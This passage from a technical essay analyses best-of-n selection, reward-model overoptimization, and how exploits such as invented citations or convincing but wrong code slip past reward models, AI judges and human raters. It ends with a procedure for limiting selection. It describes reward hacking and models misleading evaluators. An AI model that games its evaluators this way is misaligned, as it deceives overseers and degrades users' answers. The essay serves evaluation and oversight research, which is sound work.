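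The wording of the prompt also adds to the total amount of selection. If a prompt restricted a model to the one text in 1,000 that fits the description, it could make some outputs 1,000 times as likely as before. Adding a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would raise that factor to 10,000. The operator can reasonably treat the prompted model as the reference model and report a cap of ten, but only after checking the prompted model's outputs, because evidence that the unprompted model is safe is weak evidence about the prompted one.

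Another commenter suggested asking only for the work of a fairly good biologist and training the model on its own outputs, so that its "fairly good" work would gradually improve. Jermyn found this somewhat better than asking directly for a superhuman biologist, but not very comforting, because a series of small steps could still lead to a dangerous model. If anyone selects among the outputs before feeding them back, the scheme also involves repeated rounds of selection, and the limits multiply in the same way.

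### Fixing the source and counting every round

The simplest protection against compounding is to freeze the reference model. The operator keeps drawing candidates from the same stored version and never trains it on the winners, so the cap stays at n no matter how many answers people choose. The drawbacks are that every answer continues to require n samples and the model never improves.

Developers who want to keep training can restart from the original model in each round instead of continuing from the latest one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations of repeated approval training in which developers collect new comparisons and renew the reward model every round. The simulations used a gold reward model, which stands in for true quality, to measure how much each policy exploited its reward model's errors. Exploitation shrank over the rounds as the reward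 models improved, with little further gain after three. Restarting from the original model was the most robust option, although it left less room for optimization. This makes sense because restarting discards the selection that earlier rounds built into the model but keeps what the reward model has learned from people.

A compromise is to mix outputs from the original model into each round's training data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this can keep the KL divergence bounded over any number of rounds, and the same reasoning gives a cap on upweighting. Suppose 20% of each training set consists of best-of-4 winners and the rest comes from the original model. Each round's cap is then 0.8 plus 0.8 times the previous cap, so it rises from 1 to 1.6 and then 2.08, but never passes 4. If winners make up 25% or more of each training set, the calculated cap grows without limit. Using best-of-4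 to select from the finished model's outputs would multiply the cap by four again.

Mixing in real data does not correct for bad judgments. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers altered some of the preference labels used to choose images for retraining, and adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the models. This agrees with the calculation, in which a small share of original data sets no ceiling.

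None of these measures removes selection that took place before the freeze. To avoid that selection, the operator would have to take the reference model from a stage before any approval training. Such a model hasn't learned to please these particular raters, but it usually follows instructions less well, so the operator may need a larger n to get equally good answers. Its training data also reflects selection, because people wrote much of the text to persuade others, and recent web data contains AI outputs that users picked from several alternatives. An operator who buys access to a commercial model may not be able to get such an early version.

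If selection has to happen in several places, the operator can keep a single total for all of it. The caps multiply, so their logarithms, measured in bits, add. Two training rounds of best-of-4 use four bits, a choice among eight sets of instructions uses three, a final best-of-4 uses two, and letting users ask once for a new set of candidates uses one more. The total is ten bits, or a factor of 1,024. The operator might describe this system as "best-of-4", which counts only the final selection.

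Reinforcement learning is hard to include in this count. Sessa and colleagues show that, ignoring repeated outputs, best-of-n is the exact result of training with a KL penalty of weight 1/(n−1) when the reward is the logarithm of an output's percentile. A penalty weight of 0.1 would then count as best-of-11, or about 3.5 bits. This conversion doesn't work for ordinary approval scores, because training can make a rare output many times more likely while the KL divergence stays small. The number of bits to count for planning inside the model is also unknown.

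Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of how the trusted people behave, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to requesting help from a person. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the people would. A cap of n relative to the imitator is then also a cap of n relative to the people, and actions they would never take keep a probability of zero.

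This would fully answer the objection about imitators, but nobody knows how to build one at a practical scale. Using several models in place of the set of explanations may be a step towards it, though the researchers hesitate to recommend that where mistakes could be catastrophic. The imitator also needs people available to answer its queries, although these become less frequent over time. Until something like it exists, an operator has to treat the model that supplies the candidates as the starting point, and measure how often that model produces exploits now instead of relying on how rare they were in an ancestor.

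## What more candidates do to quality when a reward model chooses

When a reward model chooses between candidates, adding the first few nearly always improves true quality. In many experiments, quality later declines as more are added, even though the winner's approval score keeps rising. The *turning point* is the amount of selection at which this decline begins. It varies greatly between reward models, and researchers found no turning point for some of the stronger ones in the range they tested.

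### The 2022 experiment with a stand-in for people

Measuring how quality changes over thousands of candidates would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated the scores from this "gold" reward model as true quality. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. Each smaller model then picked winners from the outputs of a version of GPT-3, and the gold model scored the winners.

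The gold score rose with n and then fell. A simple curve fitted the results well:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the winners' average gold score relative to the reference model's average, and the KL divergence comes from the best-of-n formula, log n − (n−1)/n. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The researchers found this curve by trial and error on data up to n = 1,000. It then accurately predicted the results of one experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, which is better evidence for the curve than its fit to the earlier data.

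R peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero, at d = α/2β. Quality there is α²/4β above the reference model's average. The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. Because n grows exponentially with KL divergence, losing the whole gain takes many more candidates than reaching the peak. If quality peaks at 2 nats, or about 19 candidates, the winners don't become as bad as unselected outputs until 8 nats, or about 8,100 candidates.

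The next table shows the share of the largest possible gain that best-of-n achieves, calculated from the curve for two reward models. One has its turning point at 2 nats and the other at 4 nats.

| Candidates (n) | Turning point at 19 candidates | Turning point at 147 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 39% |
| 4 | 81% | 64% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 64 | 93% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 95% |
| 60,000 | −53% | 66% |

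Average quality changes slowly near the turning point. An operator who uses 64 candidates when 19 would be best loses only 7% of the gain, and one who stops at four still gets most of it. Someone who cares only about the average therefore needs only a rough estimate of the turning point. The risk of rare exploits is more sensitive to the number of candidates. In the running example, going from 16 candidates to 64 raises the risk of an invented citation from 7.7% to 27%.

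### What moved the turning point, and what didn't

Larger reward models gave better winners and a smaller β, and both constants changed smoothly with the model's size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the winners' quality, but training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

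The size of the model that produced the candidates mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained less from selection because its unselected outputs were already better, but the two models had almost the same gap between approval and gold score, and their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that a turning point measured on one model will carry over to a larger one.

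The best-of-n curve doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, where the fitted curve was R = d(α − β log d) and both the gains and the losses came at much higher KL divergences. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal approval scores, though reinforcement learning still began with a wider gap between approval and gold scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

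The experiment's main limitation, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that it measures only the loss from imitating the gold reward model imperfectly and leaves out the loss from the gold model's own mistakes. The gold model was trained on people's choices, so if people tend to fall for invented citations, it will probably score them highly too. The labels were also unusually clean, because they always favored the output with the higher gold score, while people often disagree with one another and with themselves.

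### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Noise alone doesn't explain a decline in quality as candidates are added. Suppose that quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then has an approval score 2.50 above average, with 1.25 from quality and 1.25 from error. Both parts rise to 1.66 with 64 candidates and to 2.29 with 1,000, so the winner keeps getting better even though the reward model overrates it by more.

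The outcome changes if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. If the errors have the same standard deviation but exponential tails (a Laplace distribution), quality levels off at 1.41 standard deviations above average, and any further rise in approval score comes only from larger errors. If the tails are heavier still, the quality gain disappears. Kwa and colleagues prove this for a rule that accepts any output whose approval exceeds a threshold. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. An extremely high score is then almost always due to one extreme error, so it is not evidence of quality. This threshold rule is a quantilizer, so picking at random from the best-rated fraction does not protect against such errors if the fraction is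 tiny.

Best-of-n has some advantage here over training with a KL penalty, where average approval can grow without limit with almost no KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that under best-of-n, average approval grows no faster than a power of log n if the tails are thinner than those of a power law. This limits how extreme the winner's score can be, but quality can still fall.

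Even without heavy tails, quality declines if errors are concentrated among the top-rated outputs, as the running example shows. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution, and that a reward model ranks any answer with an invented citation above all the others but is otherwise perfect. The table gives the winner's average quality, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Candidates (n) | Invented citation does no other harm | Invented citation costs 3 standard deviations of quality |
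|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 256 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | −1.9 |

In the middle column, quality falls because an answer with an invented citation wins regardless of its quality. It recovers slightly at 1,000 candidates because the pool then holds about five such answers and the reward model picks the best of them. In the last column, quality starts to fall earlier, at around 20 candidates, and selection eventually does much more harm than good. This reward model is wrong about only one output in 200, so it would look excellent in a test on ordinary outputs.

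*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. When a reward model is inaccurate on highly rated outputs, the outputs it selects can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but their win rate collapses as the divergence grows. Errors on poorly rated outputs matter far less because selection rarely returns those outputs.

Even with perfectly normal scores, quality can fall if the reward model is less consistent about bad answers than about good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* works out a case in which correct answers score higher on average but the scores of incorrect answers vary more. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above its mean. The best incorrect answer therefore catches up with the best correct one at about

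n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose that correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of one. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the crossover comes at about seven candidates. If it is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000. The formula is only a rough guide, especially for small n, but it shows why nobody can guess a turning point from a reward model's average accuracy. A modest change in how much the scores vary can move it by a factor of several hundred.

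Kwa and colleagues think that some dependence between errors and quality explains the decline in the 2022 experiment. The open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, and light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause a decline. They suggest that the outputs with the largest errors tend to have features that are bad by the true standard. Gao and colleagues give a plausible example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and selection then favors answers far longer than anyone wants. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones, which nobody outside the company can easily check.

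### What theory guarantees when n is large

Huang and colleagues analyzed the loss from best-of-n, meaning how far the winner's average quality falls short of what an ideal chooser would get. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that once n is large enough the loss is at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε·√n

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs. C is the average factor by which an ideal chooser would raise the probability of the outputs it returns. If one answer in ten is correct and the ideal chooser always returns a correct one, C is 10. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows with n and matches the earlier limit on the winner's average overrating, up to a constant.

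The two terms balance when n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), leaving out constants and logarithms. A reward model with one-tenth of the error therefore justifies about 4.6 times as many candidates and reduces the guaranteed loss by the same factor. The researchers also constructed cases in which the loss grows with √n, so no better general guarantee is possible. These worst cases, designed to make best-of-n fail, prove that it can degrade with any imperfect reward model, but they give little evidence of how often it does.

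The difficulty with best-of-n, in their analysis, is that one number does two jobs. It sets how widely the operator searches for good answers and also how much the operator trusts the scores. Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates the two. It multiplies each output's probability by

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The operator chooses β, and λ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to one. Outputs that score below λ are never returned, and above λ the factor rises linearly with the score. In practice, the operator draws n candidates, calculates λ from their scores, and considers them one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor and returning the first one accepted.

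The rule also limits how much it can multiply any output's probability. If scores run from 0 to 1 and average J, λ is at least J − β, so the multiplier is at most 1 + (1−J)/β. With an average score of 0.5 and β = 0.05, no output becomes more than 11 times as likely, apart from small errors in estimating λ. Drawing more candidates brings the result closer to the intended distribution without raising this cap. For any fixed β, the quality guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, and with the best β the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to ε instead of ε^(2/3).

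### What happened with 8,192 candidates

Huang and colleagues tested both rules on questions with checkable answers: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), advanced math problems (MATH), and college-level math and chemistry questions (MMLU). They used four reward models, ranging from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ArmoRM (about 8 billion). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy, relative to a single unselected answer, for candidates from Mistral-7B, an open language model.

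| Reward model, smallest to largest | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic rule | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-based | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-based | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

The weakest reward model, OASST, made the answers worse than no selection, while the other three kept large gains. The results were much the same across four reference models. OASST ended below the unselected answers in nine of eleven combinations of reference model and task, although the shortfalls on the small MMLU test could be due to chance. The other three reward models ended above the unselected answers on average in all 33 of their combinations, even when choosing among 8,192 candidates.

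Accuracy that ends above its starting point may still have peaked higher at a smaller n. In some combinations, however, accuracy kept rising with n. The researchers looked closely at one word problem and found a likely reason. Among the thousands of answers sampled for that problem, ArmoRM's highest score for an incorrect answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so with enough candidates it would always choose a correct one.

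The pessimistic rule mostly helped where the reward model was poor. With ArmoRM it lost part of the gain because it discounted reliable scores. The comparison also somewhat favors the rule, since the researchers used the best β for each combination but didn't tune n for best-of-n. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n did about as well. Their theory explains this by predicting that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. The rule may help more when quality comes in degrees, as it does for long written answers, but their small trial on open-ended questions was too noisy to tell.

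### Penalizing answers the reward model hasn't seen

Alternatively, the operator can lower the scores of unusual candidates and then choose the top one. *From Curiosity to Caution* tests this with a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network's prediction error is larger for answers unlike those it was trained on, so the operator subtracts a multiple of that error from the approval score and picks the highest result. Training the network requires sample answers from the reference model but no human judgments.

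A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the candidates, and the reward model was again OASST. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K questions but also tested it on MATH-500 (harder math problems) and BigBench-Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks). Each entry gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
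|---|---|---|---|
| Approval score only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Approval score with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline. The paper describes accuracy as improving steadily with n, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. It also claims a 15.5% improvement over plain best-of-n at large n, but that figure compares the penalized method's peak with the plain method's result at 512 candidates. With both at 512 candidates, the improvement is still large, at 13.4%.

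The last row of the table casts doubt on the idea that the penalty rescues a useful score. Ignoring the approval score and choosing the most familiar answer did nearly as well as using the penalized score on GSM8K, and better on the other two tests. At large n, OASST apparently contributed very little, and on BigBench-Hard it made the results much worse. The paper gives one example of what OASST may have rewarded, a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format but got a very high score. OASST ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000. With the penalty, the correct answer came first.

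The penalty depends on exploits being unfamiliar, and its effect varied with how the researchers measured familiarity. Using a network with random features as the target helped much less. A larger predictor that matched the reward model's activity more closely did slightly worse, probably because it could also predict that activity on unusual answers. An invented citation in otherwise ordinary prose would be harder to catch than a badly formatted answer. If one in 200 of the reference model's answers contains an invented citation, the predictor's training data will include many of them, and it may treat them as normal.

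### Does better scoring make a limit unnecessary?

The case for relying on better reward models is fairly strong for average quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 answers to questions on math, coding, factual knowledge and other subjects. A model's benchmark score correlated with the quality of its choices (correlation 0.87). Together with the results at 8,192 candidates, this suggests that an operator whose winners get worse as n grows should first look for a better reward model.

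But a benchmark score doesn't show that the turning point is out of reach. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a family of reward models and reported that they outperformed much larger ones, and that the 8-billion-parameter versions improved more than any rival as n grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* tested two of the smallest versions, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Accuracy rose and then fell with both, and neither did as well as the older OASST. This doesn't refute the claim about the larger versions, but it shows that recent, carefully trained reward models can still have a turning point within 512 candidates on grade-school math.

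The evidence that a limit is unnecessary also comes almost entirely from questions with a single correct answer. A wrong answer to a math problem counts as one mistake, whatever caused it, so average accuracy captures all the harm. In other uses, a few of the selected responses may do far more damage than the rest, and they can go unnoticed while the average is still rising. An operator can check thousands of math answers against a key, but someone has to read an essay carefully to find out whether it misrepresents its sources.

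In these experiments, better scoring means scoring closer to the correct answers. Most reward models instead learn to predict what people will approve of. People tend to be swayed by invented citations, so even a perfect predictor of their approval would score answers containing them too highly.

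## What more candidates do when people or AI judges choose

The evidence about people is much less direct than the evidence about reward models. An ideal experiment would show people 2, 4, 16 or 64 candidates for the same prompt, let them choose, and check the winners for exploits, but none of the studies described here did that. In the closest one, a reward model chose among a fixed number of candidates and the researchers measured how people responded. In another, the public compared two answers at a time, and companies used the votes to choose among many versions of a model. One experiment with AI judges did vary the number of candidates.

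### Replies selected to persuade people

Early studies mostly measured whether people liked the selected outputs. The WebGPT experiment, for example, showed that selection raised approval, but it is weaker evidence about true quality because the evaluators could fall for the same exploits as the people whose comparisons trained the reward model.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on people and the accuracy of the outputs separately. Nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. To make some models more persuasive, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283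 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, this reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, from 12 candidates in the second study and 20 in the third.

With two Llama models, choosing the best of 12 raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A language model with web search rated the claims for accuracy, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate but had no significant effect on persuasion.

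The false claims were probably a by-product of selection and not the reason it worked. Replies persuaded people more when they contained more factual claims, and the selected replies contained more of them. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no evidence that false claims persuaded people better than true ones. People were apparently persuaded by the amount of information without checking it, so selection favored replies with many claims, some of them false.

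Two points of accuracy is a small loss for a best-of-12 system, but the selection was stronger than "best-of-12" suggests because conversations lasted seven turns on average. If each turn included one selected reply, the cap on upweighting for a whole conversation would be 12⁷, or about 36 million. However, the reward model chose only among replies to the same instructions, so it had less variety to choose from. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety also explains why selection had so little effect on the commercial models' persuasiveness, which did not change in the second study and rose by 0.8 points in the third. The models differed between the studies, so we can't tell from these results whether 20 candidates have a larger effect than 12.

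The losses grew when selection was combined with other pressures. The researchers estimated that under the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, personalization and training, a conversation would contain about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate. The study average was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, so the number of false claims per conversation would rise from about 0.9 to 6.6.

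### Many versions of a model, one published score

Public leaderboards apply selection to whole models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site combines the votes into a score for each model. A developer who enters several versions and publishes only the best score is doing best-of-n, with the public as raters.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could do this privately. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over three months. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models, and they disclose this.)

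They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to see how much scores could differ by chance alone. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The uncertainty intervals overlap in both pairs, so neither difference is remarkable by itself, but a developer allowed to hide the lower score benefits from chance in both cases.

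The width of those intervals allows a rough estimate of the winner's curse. Each identical copy's score had an interval of about 21 points on either side, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 if these are 95% intervals. If all the versions were equally good, the best score would exceed the true one by about 6 points with two versions, 9 with three, 17 with ten and 22 with 27. Real differences between versions add to the gain from choosing. Singh and colleagues simulated this but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

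Collecting new votes on the winner would remove the part of the gain that came from chance, but not any advantage the winner has because it suits voters' tastes, including mistaken ones. Singh and colleagues show that a model can learn those tastes. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The test can't distinguish better answers from answers that merely please this audience.

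They recommend setting a public limit on private versions, for example three per company at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Publishing the scores matters more, because a company could test nine batches of three and still choose among 27. If all the scores were public, anyone could see how many versions had competed and discount the best score accordingly.

### An AI judge with up to 16 candidates

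Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, varied how many candidates an AI judge could choose from. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. The judge read the problem and each program, without running any code, and decided whether the program was correct. Best-of-n then picked at random among the programs the judge had passed. Zhou checked the selected programs with tests the judge never saw.

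With one candidate per problem, the judge passed about 47% of the programs, and 27% worked. With 16 candidates, it passed about 88% of the winning programs, but only 29% worked. The gap between the share that passed and the share that worked therefore grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. Some of that growth was inevitable, because a larger pool is more likely to contain at least one program that the judge will pass. The more worrying result is that the share of working programs rose by only two points.

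The judge had looked at least somewhat useful in Zhou's initial audit, where it passed about 88% of the working programs and 45% of the faulty ones. If it filtered a mixed pile of programs, 30% of which worked, about 46% of those it passed would work. Choosing among 16 attempts at the same problem did much worse, probably because attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together, so on a hard problem every program the judge could pass was wrong.

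Zhou had other judges assess the same 1,920 programs, and gave some of the judges both a strict and a lenient version of the instructions. The table shows the gap at 16 candidates, in percentage points. A negative number means the judge passed fewer winners than actually worked.

| AI judge | Strict instructions | Lenient instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, which also wrote the programs | +59 | not reported |
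| Qwen3-8B | +38 | not reported |
| Gemma-3-12B | +52 | +64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11 | +72 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9 | +16 |

In the initial audit, strict instructions made the Llama judge reject nearly everything, including 90% of the working programs, and milder ones made it accept nearly everything, including 92% of the faulty ones. Its ability to tell good programs from bad hardly changed. An operator who tested only the strict instructions might conclude that the judge resists exploits, when it was rejecting nearly all programs, good or bad.

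Using several judges helped less than one might hope. Three judges from two model families all passed 16% of the faulty programs, more than twice the rate expected if the judges erred independently of each other. At that rate, a pool of 16 faulty programs would have a 94% chance of containing at least one that all three judges pass, if the panel's mistakes were independent from one program to the next.

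Making a judge work out its own solution before assessing the candidate helped more. With 16 candidates, this reduced the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge's gap from 38 to 23 points. But it made the smallest judge slightly worse, because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method suits problems with a checkable answer, and Zhou does not settle how to extend it to open-ended writing.

The gap can never exceed the share of winners that are wrong, so even a gullible judge will seldom be fooled when the model is nearly always right. In experiments that trained models against a judge's verdicts, Zhou found large gaps where accuracy was low and small or negative ones where it was high.

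### Good agreement overall, poor choices between candidates

Operators often check a judge by measuring how closely its scores match some trusted standard over a large set of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this check can mislead. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a 0–100 scale. The answers came from several versions of Llama, and each already had a reference score in the dataset.

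The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n depends only on the second correlation, because it compares answers to a single prompt. About 80% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, so a judge could get a high overall correlation just by recognizing which prompts tended to produce good answers. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Its picks improved on random ones by 21% as much as a perfect chooser's would have.

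Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg instead asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and the share of the possible gain it achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates both methods' results. In stricter tests with four candidates, comparing pairs did not always help.

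When a judge's coarse scores produce ties, picking at random among the tied candidates selects less strongly than taking a single winner. This limits selection only on differences that the judge misses. An exploit that scores above the tied group still wins every time, so an operator with such a judge could lose most of the quality gain from extra candidates and keep the full increase in the risk of that exploit.

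In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on research agents, which search for sources over many steps and then write a report. They copied records of the agents' work, planted one flaw in each copy, and checked whether the judge scored the original higher. The best of 14 judges succeeded in 46% of cases for flaws in reasoning, 55% for flaws in the use of search tools and 48% for flaws in the final report. Ties counted as failures, so guessing would not necessarily have scored 50%. Two judges scored zero on reasoning flaws, presumably because they often gave both versions the same score. The best result was 52% for the group of report flaws that included fake and misattributed citations.

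Accuracy fell further when the judge had to pick the original from among four to seven flawed copies. The drop was largest when the judge read the whole record of the agent's work instead of only the report.

This drop could occur even if the judges paid just as much attention, because the original has to outscore every flawed copy to win, which is harder than outscoring one. Suppose a judge prefers the original to any given copy 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will pick the original over four copies 66% of the time and over seven copies 48% of the time. Accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at a larger n.

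### What carries over from AI judges to people

The same arithmetic applies to human raters. A person who beats chance on pairs will find it harder to pick the one sound answer out of eight, and ratings on a five-point scale will produce ties. Agreement between human raters can also look better over a mixed set of answers than among answers to the same prompt, so anyone testing them also has reason to measure their choices within a prompt.

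The error rates are much less likely to carry over. Zhou's judges had to decide by reading, whereas a programmer can run the code, and a human rater with enough time can open a cited source. People also differ from AI judges in what they like, as Hou and colleagues found for answer length. A slight change in instructions doesn't usually move people from rejecting nearly everything to accepting nearly everything, though stricter guidelines presumably shift their standards too.

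Some evidence suggests that people share the central weakness of rewarding an answer for looking right. Zhou cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people preferred convincingly written answers to correct ones, and one by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval taught language models to mislead their evaluators. The persuasion experiments are consistent with this, since people responded to the number of claims, apparently without separating true ones from false ones. None of this evidence quantifies how fast exploits increase with n when people choose.

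### Does attention thin as the list grows?

A person with ten minutes to judge 16 answers probably reads the sixteenth less carefully than the first, while an AI judge that scores candidates separately treats them all the same way. With human raters, a larger n may therefore reduce how carefully each answer is judged as well as increase the amount of selection.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, offers a way to think about this, although the theory covers only comparisons between two candidates. It describes a rater's choice by the formula

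log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β·Δ

where Δ is how much better A is by the rater's own careful judgment, β is how much attention the rater gives to the difference, and η stands for everything that works without careful reading, such as habit, formatting or the order of the answers. When β is close to zero, the quality difference has almost no influence and η decides.

The formula separates two reasons why raters might split evenly. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that takes effort to see, such as an invented citation. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A reward model trained in the usual way treats both as a small difference in quality, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't distinguish the two cases.

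Inattention also increases the number of judgments an operator needs to learn which answer is better. The information in one choice about Δ is proportional to β², so halving attention roughly quadruples that number. In a separate dataset of visual comparisons, sensitivity to differences varied sixfold between individuals, and response times gave information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. Xing also found that votes on Chatbot Arena contain more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would produce. Either uneven attention or differences in voters' tastes could cause this.

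The table shows a simple calculation of how spreading a rater's attention over more candidates could affect best-of-n. In this calculation, quality and rating errors are both normally distributed, with the same standard deviation when there are four candidates. In the second column, the rater spends the same time on each candidate however many there are. In the third, the rater's total time is fixed, so each candidate gets less time as n grows, and the variance of the errors rises in proportion. The entries are the winner's average quality, in standard deviations above the mean.

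| Candidates (n) | Same time per candidate | Same total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 0.57 |

If total reading time is fixed, quality peaks at about nine candidates and then declines, even without exploits or heavy-tailed errors. By contrast, ordinary errors of constant size never make extra candidates harmful. The position of the peak depends on the assumptions, and real raters may waste less time by skimming most of the list and reading a few promising candidates closely. Still, an operator who raises n without adding reading time could lose quality.

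Exploits that careful reading would expose probably also succeed more often when raters spend less time on each candidate. In the running example, one output in 200 contains an invented citation. Suppose raters catch half of these when there are four candidates. If the share they catch falls in proportion to the time per candidate, it drops to one in eight with 16 candidates. The chance that an invented citation wins then rises from 1.0% to 6.8%, compared with 3.9% if raters still caught half.

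Two effects work in the other direction. First, a rater who gives up and picks almost at random applies little selection, so exploits win about as often as they occur in the reference model. This helps only if the choice is random. In Xing's terms, η remains when attention disappears, so a tired rater may still favor whichever answer looks longest or most confident. Second, raters can notice problems by comparing candidates. If 15 answers agree and one relies on a source that none of the others mention, a rater may check that one more closely. GPT-5 did better when it compared answers directly, which suggests that comparison can reveal differences that separate scores hide, although that test used pairs.

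An operator can keep raters' attention steady by showing them two candidates at a time and comparing the winners in further rounds. Choosing among 16 candidates this way takes 15 comparisons, and the final winner is still the best of 16, with the same cap on upweighting. That cap holds even if the raters stop paying attention.

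## Setting the limit and checking that it holds

An operator can calculate a sensible number of candidates from how often the reference model produces exploits and how much harm one exploit does. The formula is short, and most of the work is estimating how often exploits occur and checking that the number still suits the system once people are using it.

### The procedure

1. Fix the reference model. Store one version, with its prompt and sampling settings, and draw every candidate from it.
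2. Audit a random sample of its outputs and a sample of winners, more carefully than raters normally judge. The share of exploits in the random sample estimates their frequency, ε. (Earlier, ε stood for a reward model's error.)
3. State the loss L from one exploit, in the same units as true quality.
4. Calculate n from ε and L.
5. Test that n on fresh careful judgments that played no part in choosing it.
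6. Count every round of selection between the audited model and the user, and keep the product of their caps at or below n.
7. Write down in advance which findings will lower n, and by how much.

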